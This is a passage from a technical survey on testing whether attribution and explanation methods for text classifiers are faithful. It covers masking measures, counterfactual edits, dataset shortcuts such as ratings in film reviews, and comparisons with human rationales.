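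In the 0.3% case, the model clearly used both the name and the rest of the review. Its reliance on the name is a matter of degree, so an explanation that ranks "dull" above the name could be right for some reviews. The experimenter knows only the name's average effect, so a fair test would compare the size of the scores with the size of that effect.

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect inside the network. They recorded the signals that the bad actor's name produced along one internal path, then inserted them while the model read the same positive reviews with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy; the rest came through other paths. Interventions like this can give evidence of what a model relies on without using any attribution method.

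### Tests on newer language models

With language models, experimenters can put the decisive evidence in the prompt. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families a list of examples and asked them to continue the pattern. Most examples fit two rules, so turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. One example, turning "vvv" into "vvvvv", fits only the first rule. A model that applies the right rule must have used that example, so a good explanation should rank it first, or at least in the top two, since the model also has to compare it with another example.

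Ye and colleagues first trained the models on these tasks and kept only correct answers. Erasing one example at a time and measuring the change in the output generally identified the decisive example best. They call this somewhat obvious, because the task can't be solved without that example. Among the other methods, the size of the gradient often beat integrated gradients and attention weights, much as it did for BERT. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, but self-explanations, in which the model named the most informative example, worked well on them.

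No method was reliable across tasks and models. Some often failed even when the prompt was a list of letters with numbers and the model only had to look one up. The test covers only whole examples, so it can't show whether a method would pick the right words within a film review.

Several attribution studies from 2026 check their methods in other ways. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, point out that most existing methods were made for encoder models, the family that includes BERT. They evaluate their alternative partly by its agreement with human annotations, which measures plausibility. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores features inside a language model rather than words, and compares each score with the effect of strengthening or weakening that feature. Across 116 features, the correlation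 between the size of the SHAP score and the size of the effect was only about 0.26 to 0.28, and the scores did not reliably predict the effect's direction.

Other studies remove words and observe how the output changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this for six models, and *DMDIntel* (2026) masks the words that each method ranks highest. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that scores from one such test are comparable between methods only if each method leaves the same expected amount of text in place.

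Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network can be used to check removal tests, because the true ranking of the explanation methods is known. When the network ignored colours outside its design, the ranking from a deletion test had a correlation of 0.61 with the true ranking. When the network was changed to respond unpredictably to those colours, as a trained network might respond to a damaged input, the correlation fell to 0.47. The correlation for a test that inserts pixels step by step fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

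## Masking experiments: which words a trained model depends on

When a human rationale and a model explanation disagree, hiding each set of words in turn can show which set the prediction depends on more. These masking tests work on an existing model, whereas planting a shortcut requires training a special model, and the results may not carry over to the one someone uses.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

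Many studies use two measures that DeYoung and colleagues included in ERASER. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives its predicted label on the full text x, and let R be a set of words:

comprehensiveness(R) = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency(R) = p(x) − p(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that removing R costs the model a lot of confidence. For sufficiency, a low value is good, because it means that R alone gives almost the same prediction as the full text. (Human rationales can also be comprehensive or sufficient, but there the question is how much of the evidence for the label they contain. Here it is how the model reacts.)

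Removing R leaves the words outside R, so the comprehensiveness score of R equals the sufficiency score of those words.

### The film sentence under masking

In the running example, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", the person marked "acting" and "superb", and the explanation consists of "but", "superb" and "plot". Suppose the model gives these probabilities of "positive" (all illustrative):

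| Text | P(positive) | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 0.92 | |
| Without the person's words | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Without the explanation's three words | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Without three random words (average of many draws) | 0.88 | 0.04 |

Removing the explanation's words reverses the prediction, while removing the person's words lowers the model's score little more than removing random ones. This supports the explanation and suggests that the person and the model really do rely on different words. "Superb" is in both sets, and removing it together with "acting" lowers the score by only 0.07, so most of the 0.52 drop from removing the explanation's words must involve "but" or "plot", which the person didn't mark. The token F1 of 0.40 could not show any of this. The test doesn't establish whether using "but" is a shortcut or a sensible way to read the sentence.

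Now suppose the results were reversed, with 0.40 after removing the person's words and 0.85 after removing the explanation's. The model would then depend on the words the person marked, and the explanation would have missed at least one that matters, probably "acting", which suggests method error.

The random words show how much the prediction drops when any three words are removed. Strictly, the person's two words need their own baseline of two random words, since removing more words usually lowers the prediction more.

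### When several words carry the same evidence

A small drop is harder to interpret than a large one. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "moving", and the model outputs 0.90 if either word is present and 0.50 if neither is. Removing "superb" changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is 0, the same as an irrelevant word's. But "superb" alone is enough to produce 0.90, so its sufficiency score is also 0, which is the best possible result. The output drops only when both words are removed, which gives the pair a comprehensiveness of 0.40.

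The same thing could happen in the film sentence. Without the person's words it reads "The plot is thin but the is", and a model might predict praise from "thin but". It could then output 0.85 even if it had relied on "superb" in the full sentence. Running the model on only "acting" and "superb" is one way to check. An output near 0.92 would mean these words are enough for the prediction and the rest of the sentence duplicates their evidence. An output near 0.50 would support the original reading that the model makes little use of them.

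*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, by Carton, Rathore and Tan, describes a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, only one of which the annotator marked. The marked attack alone fully preserved the model's prediction, but removing it lowered the probability by only 0.001 because the other attack remained.

### How human rationales do on masking tests

Carton and colleagues applied both measures to human rationales in six datasets: Wikipedia comments that may contain personal attacks, film-review sentences, full film reviews, MultiRC (questions about a passage), FEVER and e-SNLI. They tested two older methods that don't use neural networks, logistic regression and random forests, and two neural networks, an LSTM and RoBERTa (a 2019 transformer closely related to BERT).

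RoBERTa was generally the most accurate model, yet on five of the six datasets the human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests. Their comprehensiveness was higher for RoBERTa, between 0.3 and 0.5, and very low for the two older methods. One possible reason for both results is that a weak classifier is often unsure even with the full text, so removing words can't lower its confidence much. Someone who switched to a better model might wrongly conclude from the lower sufficiency that the rationales had become worse.

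#### Comparing with an empty text

To put different models on a common scale, Carton and colleagues also measured the prediction on an empty text, p(empty). After clipping both results to the range from 0 to 1, their normalised measures amount to:

normalised sufficiency = [p(R alone) − p(empty)] / [p(x) − p(empty)]

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(x) − p(x without R)] / [p(x) − p(empty)]

After normalisation, higher values are better for both measures. Suppose the film model outputs 0.50 on an empty text and 0.71 on "acting" and "superb" alone. The person's words then have a normalised sufficiency of 0.21/0.42 = 0.50, halfway between the empty text and the full sentence. Their normalised comprehensiveness is 0.07/0.42, or 0.17. The explanation's words have a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.52/0.42, or 1.24. This exceeds 1 because "thin" is still in the sentence and pushes the output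 below its level for an empty text, an effect that is no longer visible when the value is clipped to 1.

The correction matters most when a model has a default answer. One harmless Wikipedia comment had an empty human rationale because there was no attack to mark. The model predicts "no attack" for an empty text, so this rationale got a raw sufficiency of 0.971 on Carton and colleagues' scale, where 1 is best. After normalisation, rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than nothing. On FEVER, removing the rationale affected "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions, but this difference largely disappeared after normalisation. A similar difference between positive and negative film reviews remained, so a default answer can't explain it.

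Normalised scores can still be unstable. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept fluctuating, sometimes considerably. Two training runs that stop at different points could therefore give different results on the same human rationales.

#### Training on the rationales alone

Carton and colleagues also compared RoBERTa's accuracy in three setups: trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts and tested on rationales alone, and trained and tested on rationales alone. In four of the six datasets, at least one of the two setups with rationales was more accurate than the setup with only full texts. When the model was tested on rationales, training it on rationales instead of full texts improved accuracy in four datasets, most clearly on e-SNLI.

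These results can differ from the sufficiency scores, because a drop in confidence doesn't always mean more wrong answers. MultiRC and the film-review sentences had almost the same sufficiency, but testing on rationales alone raised accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on the film-review sentences.

Training a model on rationales can show whether the marked words contain usable evidence for the label, but not whether the original model used that evidence. The new model's accuracy may also be inflated, because annotators who already know the label choose words that support it, and their choice can reveal the label. For example, an annotator who has to justify a positive label on a mixed review will leave out its complaints.

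#### Fidelity curves

Neither measure shows whether a rationale contains useless words, since marking the entire text would get top scores on both. Carton and colleagues therefore removed a growing share of words at random from each rationale, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and recomputed both normalised measures at each step. They call the results *fidelity curves*. How fast each curve drops indicates how the words work together:

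| What the rationale contains | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Only words that each add something | drops fast | drops fast |
| Several words with the same evidence | drops slowly | drops fast |
| Many irrelevant words | drops slowly | drops slowly |
| Words that only work together | drops fast | drops slowly |

The review containing "superb" and "moving" illustrates the second row. If the rationale omits "moving", "superb" still supports the prediction, so the rationale is still sufficient. But "moving" then stays in the text when the rationale is removed, and it is enough by itself to produce the same prediction, so comprehensiveness falls sharply.

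Rationales for film-review sentences, full film reviews and personal attacks followed this pattern. On e-SNLI and MultiRC, where the answer depends on comparing two pieces of text, the words mostly mattered in combination. Both FEVER curves dropped fast, which fits the first row, although Carton and colleagues describe this in their text as irrelevance.

Duplicate evidence therefore seems to be normal in sentiment classification, so a small drop after removing the words a person marked is weak evidence that the model doesn't use them. The same drop would be more informative on e-SNLI, where removing one of two words that depend on each other should be enough to change the prediction.

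### Comparing explanation methods

Besides testing human rationales, masking can rank explanation methods. DeYoung and colleagues did this for a BERT model with an LSTM on top, averaging both measures over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. These are their results on the film reviews, with overlap as the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Word scores | Overlap with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
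|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME barely beat chance on overlap with human rationales but was the best method on both masking measures. On the commonsense questions, its overlap was below chance (0.544, compared with 0.594 for chance), yet it again did best on both masking measures. Atanasova and colleagues' CNN results showed a similar conflict between overlap and masking.

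LIME has an advantage in masking experiments because it also works by removing words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a related test, called *infidelity*, which measures how well an explanation's scores predict changes in the model's output under a chosen set of perturbations. Once those perturbations are fixed, a form of least-squares fitting gives the scores that do best on this test. A method can therefore outperform others partly because it resembles the test, even if another method would better predict how the model responds to rewording.

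### Self-explanations and attributions in language models

To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues asked 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral to classify 300 test texts each from e-SNLI and FEVER and about 100 medical biographies. Each explanation contained as many words as the human rationale for the same text. They then hid the words in each explanation and checked whether the predicted label changed.

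Before fine-tuning, the masking test was nearly useless on e-SNLI and FEVER. Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the e-SNLI pairs. When Fayyaz and colleagues hid every word of the input, Mistral and Llama 2 changed their labels on less than 2% of texts in either dataset, so even an accurate explanation could not have done well. Hiding the whole input again revealed the problem of default answers.

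They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples each from e-SNLI and FEVER, and on the biographies. These are the results for Llama 3 after ten rounds:

| Words | e-SNLI: token F1 with people | e-SNLI: labels changed | FEVER: token F1 | FEVER: labels changed | Biographies: token F1 | Biographies: labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 30.0 | 22.3% | 32.6 | 11.3% | 59.8 | 16.1% |
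| Gradient × input | 49.2 | 46.0% | 36.3 | 14.0% | 46.7 | 18.8% |
| Random words | 26.5 | 28.3% | 33.9 | 8.7% | 22.0 | 0.9% |
| Human rationale | | 51.0% | | 18.0% | | 22.3% |
| All words | | 81.3% | | 29.7% | | 73.2% |

Masking the words picked by gradient × input changed more labels than masking the self-explanations for every combination of model and dataset. On e-SNLI, masking the self-explanations of Llama 3 and Mistral changed fewer labels than masking random words. Some other gaps are small; on the biographies, for example, Llama 3's 18.8% and 16.1% differ by about three texts.

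The biographies also show how overlap can mislead. Llama 3's self-explanations agreed with people much more than gradient × input did, with an F1 of 59.8 against 46.7, but hiding them changed no more labels. (When the model was wrong, the two figures describe explanations of different labels.)

In eight of the nine combinations, hiding the human rationale changed at least as many labels as hiding the words chosen by the best explanation method. This would correspond to the pattern in the film example that suggests method error. Fayyaz and colleagues likewise conclude that the explanation methods have room to improve. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence mentions five children playing and the second says there are ten. People marked "five" and "ten", while Llama 3 listed "children" and "playing". Hiding the two numbers removes the contradiction, so a model that does the task correctly should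 change its answer.

Brandl and Eberle's masking tests favoured self-explanations instead. The results may conflict partly because the measures differ. Brandl and Eberle tracked probabilities, while counting changed labels misses any drop too small to change the label. In a two-label task, that count treats a fall in the predicted label's probability from 0.92 to 0.55 the same as no fall.

Fine-tuning also changes what the models depend on. Hiding the human rationale changed 44% of Mistral's labels on the biographies before fine-tuning, but only 14% afterwards. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use more cues, so it could rely on the words that remained. The human rationales were the same in both tests, so the drop reflects a change in the model.

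### The objection that masked text is unfamiliar

A drop in confidence on a broken sentence like "The plot is thin but the is" may come from the damage rather than the missing words, an objection Hooker and colleagues raised in 2019. The film example partly addresses this, because removing random words also breaks the sentence but lowers confidence by only 0.04. However, this comparison doesn't rule out that removing "but" causes a special kind of damage.

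Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. For a particular trained model, they say, the cause of the drop is clear, because replacing the words changed the prediction. The problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on text unlike its training data, a model's behaviour depends heavily on chance factors such as its random starting values.

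Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Hiding the word leaves only a mask symbol, which never appeared in the training data, so the model never learned what to output for it. Every importance score compares the model's output for a word with its output for this symbol.

#### Changing what replaces the words

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words: deleting them, replacing them with the mask symbol, replacing the numbers that represent them with zeros, blocking the network's attention to them, and averaging predictions over likely substitutes. They removed random words from film-review sentences and from SNLI, the dataset underlying e-SNLI, and measured how much accuracy BERT and RoBERTa lost. All five methods removed the same words, so any difference in lost accuracy must come from how the words were removed.

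The mask symbol and blocked attention did the least damage. Using zeros was up to 10 points worse than using the mask symbol. Averaging over likely substitutes sounds the most natural, but it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. Choosing the replacement carefully therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Another approach is to hide each word only partly. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses the "soft" versions of both measures that Zhao and Aletras introduced in 2023. These randomly set some of the numbers that represent each word to zero, with a probability that depends on the word's importance score. In the comprehensiveness version, each number for a word with a score of 0.8 has a 0.2 probability of being kept. This avoids gaps in the sentence, but partly erased words are also unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data.

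#### Retraining

Hooker and colleagues' own test, ROAR, removes the highest-scoring words from all the texts and trains a new model on what is left. If accuracy falls, the removed words contained evidence the new model could not find elsewhere. Training on the masked texts makes them familiar to the new model, but it may learn to use "moving" when "superb" is gone, even if the original model relied on "superb". ROAR also evaluates many explanations at once, so it can't settle a disagreement about a single review.

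Hase and colleagues instead train the model on masked texts from the start. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. The differences between replacements for the missing words almost disappeared.

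It also changed which explanations looked best. On SNLI, they compared LIME with Anchors, a method that searches for a set of words that almost always keeps the prediction the same. These are the sufficiency scores in percentage points, where lower is better:

| | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained on masked texts |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Best of many random word sets | −1.5 | 15.4 |

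Anchors comes out ahead on the ordinary model but behind on the other. The last row shows why scores on ordinary models can be too good. Trying many random sets of words was enough to find small sets that made the model slightly more confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set that pushes the output close to 0 or 1.

Training on masked texts is the most convincing answer to the objection for someone who is about to train a model. It's less useful for someone who already has one, because it produces a different model that may rely on different words. Hase and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that the training removes all influence of the random starting values.

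*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful only if they predict, within some tolerance, the effects of a specified kind of change that the model met during training. By this standard, masking is a valid test only for models trained with masked contexts, which would rule out most of the masking results above. That seems too strict. Unfamiliarity with masked text is unlikely to explain all of a gap between chosen and random words as large as 0.52 against 0.04, though it could plausibly explain differences of a few points.

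### Why faithfulness tests rank explanations differently

In DeYoung and colleagues' results, the gradient scores better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency for film reviews, FEVER, MultiRC and the commonsense questions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the measures can disagree even when nothing is noisy or estimated.

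Their example has four input features, which we can treat as four words, and a model that outputs 1.00 when all four are present. Each of three explanations scores every word, and its two highest-scoring words are its rationale. Infidelity here is the average squared difference between each word's score and the drop in output when only that word is removed.

| Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
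|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation best. The first explanation correctly ranks word 1 highest, since removing that word alone lowers the output by 0.60, far more than removing any other word. Its scores also match all four single-word drops exactly. But word 1 has a large effect only when combined with other words, and words 1 and 2 alone give an output of only 0.05, so this explanation has the worst sufficiency. It also has the worst comprehensiveness, because words 3 and 4 still give 0.30 without words 1 and 2. The model never becomes less confident when a word is added, so the disagreement between the measures doesn't depend on any strange behaviour by the model.

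Shanklin and colleagues argue that this happens because explanations are presented without specifying what they mean. A list of words could mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they are enough to support it. A list of scores could predict what happens when each word changes, or only rank the words. A faithful explanation has to be accurate, so someone must decide which of these meanings to test before testing faithfulness.

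Eight existing criteria for evaluating explanations differ in three choices: which altered texts to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. A single criterion can also cover several tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that infidelity tests robustness to noise if the perturbations are small random changes to all inputs, but tests the effect of removing features if they change only a few.

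On this view, one should choose a measure that fits the explanation's use rather than look for a single correct one. Shanklin and colleagues apply this to credit denials in the United States, where lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons for a refusal. The official interpretation of the rules says that lenders may not leave out any principal reason, so evaluators can test whether an explanation omits one. Shanklin and colleagues find that even this setting justifies only some of the choices in a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed.

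The argument is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which measure different things. It is less clear that it holds for the choice between deleting a word and replacing it with a mask symbol, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether some choices of this kind are only matters of measurement. There is also a practical risk that developers will pick whichever defensible measure their own method scores best on, unless they have to name the measure and its purpose before seeing the results.

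The drop after removing "but" from the film sentence measures how much the model depended on that word. Testing whether the person's marked words would have been sufficient for the model requires showing it only "acting" and "superb".

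## Tests of the model: telling a fault from different valid reasoning

Suppose a masking test has shown that a classifier depends on "but" in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", although the person didn't mark that word. To find out whether this is a fault, we need other inputs with known right answers, on which a faulty model and a sound one would give different answers.

A fault is easier to find when the prediction is wrong. If the classifier had called the sentence negative because of "thin", comparing its answer with the correct label would reveal a fault, and the words it relied on would help explain it. But a correct prediction can rest on a shortcut, and testing the model on more texts from the same source won't expose it.

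### What counts as a shortcut

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) define a dataset artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in the task the model should learn. That task is hypothetical, and they suggest imagining expert annotators who label texts carefully sampled from wherever the model will be used.

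Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, prefer a causal definition of spurious features, in which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change whether the label applies. For example, a network may recognise seagulls by the beach behind them, but the beach is a spurious feature because the label would still apply to a seagull in a car park.

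The two definitions can conflict. Kaushik and colleagues found that simple classifiers of film reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review. If people rate horror films lower everywhere, the word is not an artifact under the first definition, but it is spurious under the second, because a review that praises a horror film is still positive. Someone could reasonably use the word to predict ratings, but should not use it to determine what a review says.

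### Ratings in film reviews

*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) reports a more obvious clue in IMDB, a widely used collection of film reviews. At least 12% of the reviews include a rating such as "3 out of 10", which gives away the label.

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) describes a program that searches for a small, fluent edit that changes a model's prediction. The paper applies it to a version of RoBERTa that classified 95.9% of test reviews correctly. One review praises the cast's "outstanding acting abilities" and ends with "7/10". Changing the rating to "4/10" made the prediction negative, although the rest of the review was still favourable.

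Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and changed the ratings in 100 test reviews that all contained one:

| Change to the rating | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Remove it | 9% |
| Replace it with ten minus the rating | 34% |
| Replace it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

The model clearly used the ratings, but it must also have used the rest of the text in most reviews. A model that used only the rating would have flipped nearly every prediction in the last row, and it would have had no basis for a prediction once the rating was removed.

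Removing the rating from a review is a fairer test of a fault than inverting it. The rest of the review usually still supports the original label, so a flipped prediction is probably a mistake. Inverting the rating makes the review contradict itself, so the correct label becomes unclear. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the rating an artifact because they assume the task is to infer sentiment from free text.

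People don't always share that assumption. Kaushik and colleagues asked workers to make negative reviews positive without unnecessary changes. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", and changed ratings were among the eight most common kinds of edit. An annotator might well mark the rating too. A model that relied only on the rating would then have high overlap with the human rationale and still fail when the rating is missing.

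A cleaner test would keep the pattern but use a sentence whose label is indisputable, such as this invented one: "3 out of 10 friends had seen it before, and we all loved it". A model that treats "3 out of 10" as a rating would lean towards labelling this sentence negative.

### Counterfactual pairs

These are all *changed-input tests*, in which an experimenter edits a text so that its correct label is known, then checks whether the model predicts that label. Kaushik and colleagues did this on a larger scale with counterfactual pairs, each consisting of an original text and an edited version with a different label. Their workers had to reverse a review's sentiment while keeping the text coherent and changing no more than necessary. The test set contains 488 such pairs.

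| Training data | Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original reviews | Linear classifier | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| 1,707 original reviews | LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,707 original reviews | BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 19,000 original reviews | BERT | 93.2% | 88.3% |

A model that ignored the edited words would give both reviews in a pair the same label. Exactly one label would be correct, so the model's accuracies on the original and edited reviews would sum to 100%. The linear classifier's accuracies add up to 131%, which means it labeled both reviews correctly in between 31% and 51% of pairs. The smaller BERT did so in between 69.6% and 82.2% of pairs. The two models differ much less in their accuracy on the original reviews alone.

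Kaushik and colleagues also took the training reviews, deleted the words that workers had edited, and trained new models on the rest. On intact test reviews, BERT scored 49.2%, no better than guessing, while the linear classifier reached 57.8% and the LSTM 60.2%. The leftover text was compatible with either label, so what those two models learned from it was probably not a statement of the reviewer's opinion. This casts some doubt on the unmarked text that Zaidan and colleagues had found useful, although their deletions were different.

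The contrast is sharper in natural language inference, the task behind the e-SNLI sentence pairs. An LSTM that saw only the second sentence labeled 69.0% of ordinary pairs correctly. When workers edited the first sentence to change the label, its accuracy fell to 15.4%, below the 34.6% from always choosing the most common label. BERT saw both sentences and had trained on all 500,000 original pairs, but its accuracy still fell from 90.4% to 54.3%.

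A lower score on edited texts may come partly from unfamiliar writing. BERT could learn to tell original reviews from edited ones with 77.3% accuracy, so the edited versions differ in more than their sentiment. Small edits do remove many simple clues, though. *Competency Problems* (2021) examined a set of yes/no questions in which many individual words predicted the answer, and found that almost none did so clearly after people made local edits.

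The locations of the edits are no better as a standard answer than marked words. When two workers edited the same review, the positions they changed had an average IoU of only 0.255. On 76 reviews, Ross and colleagues found that their program changed about 30% of the words that people had changed. Both kinds of edit reversed the model's prediction, so low overlap between them doesn't mean that either is wrong. Pairs are useful because the correct label is known.

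### Exchanging "thin" and "superb"

Exchanging the two adjectives in the film sentence gives "The plot is superb but the acting is thin". Most readers would probably call this less favourable than the original, though one should ask several people rather than assume it. Three accounts of why "but" appeared in the explanation make these predictions, together with those for two further edits:

| Sentence | The model relied on "acting" and "superb" | The model treats "but" and "plot" as praise | The model uses "but" to weight the second clause |
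|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is superb but the acting is thin | still positive | still positive | turns negative |
| The plot is thin; the acting is superb | hardly changes | less positive | less positive |
| The plot is thin but the acting is dull | negative | too positive | clearly negative |

The exchange separates the sensible reading of "but" from the other two accounts. Replacing "but" with a semicolon then helps tell whether the explanation method was wrong or the model has a shortcut. The last sentence is the best test of a fault because nobody would dispute its label. If the model scores it as noticeably more positive than "The plot is thin and the acting is dull", it is treating "but" as a sign of a positive review.

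In the first column, the model relies on exactly the words the person marked, but it still gets the exchanged sentence wrong if readers judge that sentence negative. It recognises "acting" and "superb" but not which noun "superb" describes. A model can therefore match the human rationale perfectly and still have a fault.

One sentence is too little evidence for any of this. "Thin acting" is an unusual phrase, and the odd wording might affect the model's output. An experimenter should repeat the edits with many nouns and adjectives and look at the average change.

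### Data from another source

Edited texts show the effect of one chosen change, but data from another source can expose shortcuts nobody has thought of, because many accidental patterns in one collection are absent from another. Kaushik and colleagues tested their film-review models on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews of businesses. They compared models trained on 3,400 original reviews with models trained on the same number of texts, half of them edited versions. Including the edited versions raised accuracy on the Amazon reviews from 65.9% to 82.7% for the LSTM and from 80.0% to 85.1% for BERT. Models trained on the mixed set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons on new data.

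This suggests that the models trained only on originals had relied on patterns specific to film reviews. But a low score on new data doesn't identify the pattern, and a model that relies on valid evidence can also score low if the new data lacks that evidence. "Superb acting" is a good reason to call a film review positive, but it is little help in classifying a hairdryer review. A good score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the same shortcut can work in both sources. A model that uses only ratings might do well on any site where reviewers write their ratings in the text.

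### Importance alignment

If overlap with human rationales were a sign of sound reasoning, one might expect more accurate models to overlap more. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) tested this in natural language inference with eight models: small and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA (another transformer), an LSTM, and a model that ignores word order.

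Prasad and colleagues used data from people who had tried to write sentence pairs that would fool a model. Each time a writer succeeded, they explained why their label was right and why they thought the model had failed. Prasad and colleagues turned these explanations into word scores in three ways. The simplest marked every input word that also appeared in the explanation, apart from common words like "the". The second used attributions from a model that had been given the explanation. For the third, which covered 60 examples, three of the authors marked the words they believed the writer had in mind.

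*Importance alignment* is the correlation between these scores and the size of the model's integrated gradients scores, minus the correlation obtained with a random explanation for another example. With the authors' own markings, alignment was 0.39 for the small BERT, 0.27 for the large one and 0.04 for the model that ignores word order. For all three types of transformer, the small version had higher alignment but lower accuracy than the large one.

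Alignment mostly did not correlate with accuracy. With the authors' markings, the correlation was 0.42, but this was entirely due to the model that ignores word order, which had both low alignment and low accuracy. Without that model, the correlation was −0.04. The simplest measure did correlate with accuracy, at 0.39, when calculated on all the examples each model got wrong. Alignment also didn't predict accuracy on HANS, which tests whether models assume that a sentence follows from another because it uses the same words.

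We can't tell from these scores whether the better-aligned models reasoned well, because the study included only wrong predictions. The human explanations mixed reasons for the correct label with guesses about why the model was wrong, so a high score may mean that people foresaw the model's mistake. Some of the difference between small and large transformers could also come from the use of integrated gradients. In Bastings and colleagues' planted tests, the method's accuracy on BERT depended heavily on the baseline.

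### The case for aggregate overlap

*Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, makes the best case for judging models by how much their explanations overlap with human rationales. Changed-input tests usually require someone to suspect a particular shortcut first. Bang and colleagues argue that averaging the overlap over a whole dataset can instead show whether a model tends to use the right evidence.

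The evaluation compares each image's saliency map with a region that matters to people and averages two scores over the dataset. One is the intersection over union (IoU) of the map and the region. The other, the *pointing game*, checks whether the map's most important pixel falls inside the region.

In their first experiment, they added a small coloured square to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network on pictures where the colour matched the digit, and another on pictures where the colour was random. Both networks scored at least 98% on test pictures with matching colours. But the most important pixel was on the digit in 69.9% of pictures for the network trained with random colours, and in only 4.8% for the other. Accuracy on pictures with random colours confirmed the difference, at 98.1% for the network trained with random colours and 46.1% for the other.

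A second experiment used photographs of faces in which black hair went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling. A network trained on them was 93.6% accurate on test photographs with a similar bias, but its most important pixel was never on the mouth. For a network trained on balanced data, the most important pixel was on the mouth in 26.3% of photographs. In both experiments, measuring overlap revealed a shortcut that ordinary test accuracy had not, without anyone having to specify the coloured square or the hair.

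Bang and colleagues acknowledge that saliency methods make mistakes, and say that aggregation accounts for one-off errors. Aggregation reduces errors that vary randomly from image to image, but not systematic ones. In an invented example, a perfect method would give an average overlap of 0.60, the actual method lowers it by 0.25, and scores for single images have a standard deviation of 0.30. Over 10,000 images, the average will be about 0.35 with a standard error of only 0.003, so the error of 0.25 remains even though random variation has almost no effect on the average.

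Bang and colleagues' own results on 195 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, suggest that such errors matter. IoU scores ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, a method that scores regions of an image. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, which they attribute partly to the rectangular patches that gradients produce on transformers. They advise against comparing scores between these architectures or between saliency methods. Their digit experiment largely avoids the problem because the two networks had the same design and were explained with the same method, so a systematic error would probably affect both similarly.

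Averaging also can't separate a fault from different valid reasoning. Bang and colleagues trained three networks on the balanced faces, each 92–93% accurate. The most important pixel was on the mouth in 84.0% of photographs for the first, 0.2% for the second and 39.0% for the third. The second network mostly used the nose. Judged by the mouth alone, it looks almost exactly like the network that relied on hair. Bang and colleagues regard several facial features as valid evidence of a smile, and suggest that a network that doesn't need the mouth could be preferable when people wear masks. Covering the mouths in test photographs would show whether the second network can do without them, and whether Grad-CAM had located the evidence correctly.

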